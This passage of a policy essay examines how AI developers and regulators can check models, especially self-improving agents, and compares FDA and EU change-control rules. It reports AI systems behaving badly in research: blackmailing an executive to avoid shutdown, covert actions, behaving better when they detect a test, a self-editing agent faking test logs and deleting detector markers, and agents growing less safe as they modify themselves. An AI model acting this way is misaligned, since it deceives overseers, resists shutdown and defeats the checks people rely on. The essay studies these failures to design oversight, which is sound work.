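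But each company can still largely decide what counts as compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The signatories plan to develop shared standards at regular meetings. Until they do, six companies could each hire a different auditor to check a different set of controls. Each auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the auditor to publish its findings.

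The four layers don't mention automated AI research either. A company could meet all of them while its agents did most of the work on the next model, as long as its monitoring covered hacking and weapons. If that work produced a model with dangerous aims, the promise to monitor alignment might help, but the Accord doesn't specify how much evidence of alignment is enough.

The accord has no legal force and no penalties. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Existing law might give the promises some legal weight before then, if California wins its case against OpenAI over misleading safety claims.

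By December the companies had agreed on deadlines, but most of the promised work had not been done. No signatory had yet had to choose between keeping its promises under the Accord and releasing a product. A signatory would face that choice if an auditor found a serious fault shortly before a launch and the board committee had to decide whether to delay it.

### Whether models follow their written principles under pressure

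A model that obeys a rule in its constitution may fail a task as a result, but it doesn't lose revenue. Researchers can create this conflict between rule and task thousands of times, which nobody can do with a company's decision to pause. The studies below tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their rates don't describe the latest systems.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own published rules on how models should behave. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent between developers. The study used the developers' own models as judges, so if a developer's judge finds that its model broke a rule, the developer can't easily blame an outsider's reading of the text.

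Some apparent violations come from how the principles are written. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues wrote scenarios that forced models to choose between two reasonable values. For example, a business might ask for advice on charging poorer regions less, which sets fairness against profit. Twelve leading models disagreed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. OpenAI's models were at least five times as likely to violate their published specification in scenarios that produced strong disagreement. Mittelstadt's criticism of ethical codes applies here too, because two models can both accept a principle such as fairness and do opposite things.

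Training on written rules can still have a large effect. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against deception. They then ran a wide range of unfamiliar tests to look for covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. The o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

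Part of that improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests. Its reasoning sometimes included statements that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Even at the lower rate of 0.4 per cent, a company's agent doing 10,000 tasks a day would take 40 covert actions daily, although ordinary work should prompt such actions less often than tests designed to provoke them.

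Under stronger pressure, models can disobey a plain instruction. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers and their colleagues put models in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and in 37 per cent when the instructions explicitly ruled out using personal information in this way. The scenario left the model few other ways to protect itself, so these figures show what it could do in an extreme case but are little evidence of how often such cases arise.

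In a newer example, OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra, an advanced model from late 2026, still went beyond its authority in tests, despite years of work on training models to respect limits. The scenarios and rates aren't public, so readers can't compare the result with the older experiments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, including attempts to check whether the company's tests would catch a badly behaved model. It also warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises an evaluation would pass most of the tests described here.

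None of these four studies examined a model that spent weeks helping to build its successor. Claude's constitution forbids it from going easy on its copies and successors. A developer could test whether it does so by asking it to grade anonymous models, including some of its own copies, and comparing its grades with those from independent reviewers. To test whether Claude passes on its own traits, the developer could give it control of a small training run where it could easily pass on a harmless preference, then check whether the new model had acquired that preference.

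A developer would need about 30,000 trials without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model breaks a rule less than once in 10,000 opportunities. The trials would also have to be realistic enough that the model couldn't tell them from its ordinary work.

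## Whether a check on one version holds for the next

Thirty thousand trials without a failure would be evidence about only the version of the model tested. If the developer retrains the model the next day, or an agent built on it rewrites its own memory, the result may no longer hold. Software engineers repeat their tests after every change for this reason. But if an agent changes itself every hour and a safety test takes three days, the agent will have changed 72 times by the time the test finishes.

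A developer can freeze the agent during the test, but then the approval covers only the frozen version. To approve later versions in advance, the developer has to approve the process that makes the changes. That requires evidence that the process would reject a bad version, which one version's good score doesn't provide.

### Where a check can fail

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by researchers at Renmin University of China, divides each round of self-improvement into four stages. In its example, a coding agent keeps submitting untested patches. The agent diagnoses the problem from its record of failures, proposes a new instruction for itself to run the tests before submitting, evaluates the instruction on coding tasks it has set aside, and adopts it if the results are good enough. The instruction then shapes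 the agent's later work.

Diagnosis fails when the feedback is wrong. The survey cites a study in which model-written code reviews became more favourable as the code got worse, so an agent that learned from those reviews would get no sign that its code needed fixing.

Proposing many changes makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. If a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of worthless changes and an agent proposes 80 worthless changes, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will pass, and on average four will. Some methods in the survey limit this risk by dividing a fixed allowance for error among all the attempts, but they can't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

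Evaluation can also miss changes in behaviour. In one experiment on a coding agent, the project's ordinary tests rejected only 25.3 per cent of the revisions that altered how the agent behaved. A compact set of tests designed to catch such revisions rejected 59.9 per cent of them, and wrongly rejected 4 per cent of the revisions that left behaviour unchanged.

At the adoption stage, the running system may not match the one that passed the check. An agent's skill library can drift and change its behaviour while the model's weights stay the same. Changes can also be hard to reverse. In one attack, an agent turned a poisoned record into skills of its own, which could survive after the record was gone.

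### Agents that became less safe as they learned

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues measured agents' safety before and after the agents changed themselves. The researchers, mostly from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Chinese universities, call self-modification that leads to unintended harm "misevolution".

In one experiment, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, worked through a standard set of software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies for later use. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. In another, a program optimised an agent's workflow over 20 rounds to raise its scores on coding tasks. In both experiments, the researchers tried adding a short safety instruction afterwards.

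| Agent and measure | Before | After self-modification | With a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: carried out harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: carried out harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow's design looked harmless, and a reviewer who read it would probably have approved it. The workflow produced three answers and picked the best one, but the selection step tended to prefer more detailed ones. In one case, it chose a program that actually communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation.

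Safety could decline gradually or suddenly. In one method, a model invents coding problems and trains itself on its attempts to solve them. Its safety score gradually fell over 200 training steps, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one such model's score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original score.

The sudden decline came from memory. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and researchers tested it every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety fell sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds bring good ratings. An inspector who approved the agent at round 50 would have had no warning. Each test had only ten questions, so the size of the drop is less certain than its timing.

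Agents can also create risks when they reuse tools they built for earlier tasks. Shao and colleagues gave agents running on eight leading models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task led the agent to build a tool, and the second gave it a chance to reuse that tool where security mattered. On average, the agents handled 65.5 per cent of the second tasks unsafely. Sometimes the tool was faulty. In other cases the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks, which testing the tool alone would not have caught. In a separate example, an agent built a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that can identify patients.

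Agents were even worse at vetting other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the best of six models rejected only 7.3 per cent of them. When told to check for safety before adopting anything, that model rejected 69 per cent.

The memory and workflow experiments are the best evidence that self-modification reduced safety, because they compare the same model before and after. But the memory agent's strategies added text to its context, and some of the drop in safety might have come from the extra text rather than from what the agent had learned. The tool experiments show that agents handle tools carelessly, but not that the agents were safer before they could build tools.

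### How the Darwin Gödel Machine cheated its test

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a self-editing coding agent for 80 rounds, each producing one new version. The share of real software bugs it could fix rose from 20 to 50 per cent, although the underlying language model never changed. The agent had given itself better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose among them.

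Most of that improvement seems to have been real. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the agent hadn't used during the run, the original version fixed 19 per cent of the bugs and the evolved version fixed 59.5 per cent.

But in some cases the agent also claimed to have run tests that it had never run, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which developed it with researchers at the University of British Columbia. The agent wrote a fake log in which the tests passed, and later took the log as proof that its changes worked.

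The researchers then asked the system to fix this habit. They scored each version with a detector that relied on special markers in the agent's records of tool use. Many versions solved the problem, but others removed the markers despite an explicit instruction not to. The detector therefore found nothing wrong with these versions, and one of them got a perfect score.

The researchers caught the cheating because the system kept a record of every change. Sakana AI doesn't report how many versions cheated, so the case shows that cheating can happen but not how often. It also shows that protecting the scoring program isn't enough if the agent can edit the evidence the score depends on.

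### When the system changes its own judge

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the rules for choosing which versions to build on. The hardest case Pu and colleagues discuss is a system that revises the procedure for generating and judging its future changes. They reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for such systems, a narrower definition than most.

Suppose a developer approves an agent because every change it makes to itself must pass a test with 100 dangerous requests. The agent then replaces the test with a quicker one that uses only 20 of them. A perfect score on the new test doesn't show how the agent would handle the other 80. Every later change also faces the weaker test, so one bad revision can let in many others.

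In one experiment in the survey, an evaluator evolved together with the skills it judged. When the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, one of its measures passed almost everything. A separate score for the skills rose at the same time, so anyone watching that score would have thought the system was improving.

Bad changes can also persist after a system returns to clean tests. Roesner and Kohno (2026) planted tasks in Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own improvement procedure. The tasks led the system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after the system had evolved further on a clean benchmark. The instruction disappeared in a run whose benchmark explicitly penalised the flaw. The recorded change was to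 the second agent's instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the improvement procedure is corrupted.

There is little direct evidence on whether a check on one version of a self-improving system holds for the next. The survey cites an audit of 26 studies that claimed to have improved an improvement procedure. Only four compared the old and new procedures from the same starting point and with the same budget. Pu and colleagues also looked at six systems that revise and reuse parts of their own update process. The six systems provide much better evidence about capability than about whether safety limits and human control still held after the updates.

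The survey proposes that a developer test this by copying the system, giving one copy the old improvement procedure and the other the new one, and letting both continue with the same tasks and budget. The developer would then compare the results for safety as well as skill, using tests that neither copy could edit. If the procedure for judging modifications had changed, the developer would also run the old and new judges on the same frozen versions to see which decisions differed.

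### From small agents to a company's next model

These failure rates don't predict what would happen at Anthropic or OpenAI. Most of the agents optimised a single score, and nothing in the process rewarded them for staying safe. A frontier developer gives each new model fresh safety training and tests it before release. The experiments were also short, and none covered years of successive models. The systems in the survey went through from two training cycles to 100 search rounds, although these units aren't comparable.

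Some of the mechanisms probably carry over to frontier developers' agents, which also have memories, tools and instructions that can change between tests. More capable models were affected too. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models invented memories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. GPT-5 took harmful shortcuts least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often, and none of the models took them without the memories.

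Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide self-improvement from formal proof, the most reliable, down to a model's opinion of its own work. They find that self-improvement works best where the signal is reliable. A company can test code by running it, but it has no comparable test for whether a model has a hidden aim. Capability could therefore improve reliably over many rounds while the evidence about safety got weaker.

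I would use these results to decide what a company should retest and when, but not to estimate how likely its next model is to be dangerous. They are a good reason to repeat safety tests after a change to memory or workflow, even if nobody has retrained the model.

### How American regulators approve medical software that changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already deals with a milder version of this problem. A manufacturer ordinarily has to submit a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. AI software that improves with new data could therefore need one for every major update. In December 2022, Congress wrote into law an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another application.

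The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- **A description of the changes.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific modifications, which must keep the device within its intended use.
- **A protocol for making them.** It explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, and sets the scores that a new version has to reach.
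- **An impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

In an invented example, the FDA has cleared one version of a program that flags possible bleeding in brain scans. This version finds 90 per cent of bleeds and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy scans. The manufacturer plans to retrain the program on scans from more hospitals. Under the plan, a new version must find at least 90 per cent of bleeds and wrongly flag no more than 12 per cent of healthy scans when tested on scans the developers haven't used for training.

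The first retrained version finds 94 per cent of bleeds but wrongly flags 15 per cent of healthy scans. The manufacturer can't release it under the plan, even though it finds more bleeds. A second version finds 93 per cent and wrongly flags 11 per cent, so the manufacturer can release it, tell users what has changed and monitor how it performs. The manufacturer has to return to the FDA if it wants the program to detect skull fractures as well, and generally also if it wants to change the plan, for example by raising the limit on false alarms to 15 per cent.

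The fixed limits prevent a slow decline. If each version only had to come within two percentage points of the previous one, performance could fall ten points over five updates without breaking the rule. The manufacturer also can't safely keep retraining until a version passes, because one can pass by luck, as in the earlier example of 80 proposals.

The FDA accepted such a plan before the law existed, when it authorised Caption Guidance in February 2020. Caption Guidance is AI software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. By 2025, the agency's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,000 entries, but the great majority had no plan for future changes.

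No published study seems to have tested whether patients do better or worse when a device has such a plan. A study would be difficult to do well because manufacturers that choose to write a plan may be more careful than others. For now, the scheme is evidence that a regulator can approve some changes in advance, but not that doing so is safe.

### What counts as a new system in Europe

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

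When a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. A recruitment tool could retrain each month on new applications without a new assessment, if its documentation covered that retraining. It would probably need a new assessment if it started judging candidates' personalities from video and the provider hadn't planned for this.

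The main difference is who reviews the plan, which in the United States is the FDA. In the EU, providers of most of the sensitive applications the Act lists, including recruitment tools, may carry out the assessment themselves, but an outside body usually has to assess medical devices. The high-risk rules don't start to apply until December 2027, so there is no record of how well they work.

General-purpose models come under separate rules. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is a practical way to identify major retraining, but a poor guide to safety. The memory agent in the 2025 experiments stopped refusing nearly half of harmful requests without any retraining.

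### What would work for self-improving AI

An AI developer could use a change control plan for an agent that modifies itself within narrow limits. The plan might let a research agent edit its memory and working instructions, but not its permissions, its logs or the tests it has to pass. Each new version would have to refuse at least as many of a hidden set of harmful requests as the last version that outside reviewers had examined. Both agents in the table above would have failed that test.

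The customer-service agent that went wrong around round 60 would have passed a test at round 50. A plan therefore also needs monitoring between tests and a way to restore the last good version, including its memories and skills, because a harmful instruction can survive in any of them.

A rule that no version may score worse than the one before could also block later improvements. Two ancestors of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent scored lower than their parents. If the developers had deleted every version that got worse, they might never have found the best one. They could avoid this by allowing weaker versions inside a sealed test environment and applying the limits only when a version starts real work or helps build a successor.

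The requirement to list changes in advance is much harder to apply to self-improving AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine devised its own improvements, and the purpose of the experiment was to find changes that people hadn't thought of. The FDA would consider "the agent will improve its code" too vague for a plan. A developer could instead specify which parts of the system may change and what effects are unacceptable, but that gives weaker protection. In the Hyperagents experiment, adding one instruction caused later versions to write insecure code.

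Medical software also has a defined job, such as detecting bleeding on a brain scan, and doctors can usually establish whether there is bleeding. A new general-purpose model may have abilities that nobody looked for in the old one, so it could pass every planned test and still be dangerous in a new way. It might also recognise when it is being tested, which a program that reads brain scans cannot do.

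The rule that changes to the plan must go back to the regulator would transfer well, because it covers cases where a system revises how it judges itself. But American developers would first have to be under a regulator with the power to refuse changes. And if a system improved mainly by revising how it judges itself, as it might under full RSI, most of its important changes would fall outside the plan and need individual approval.
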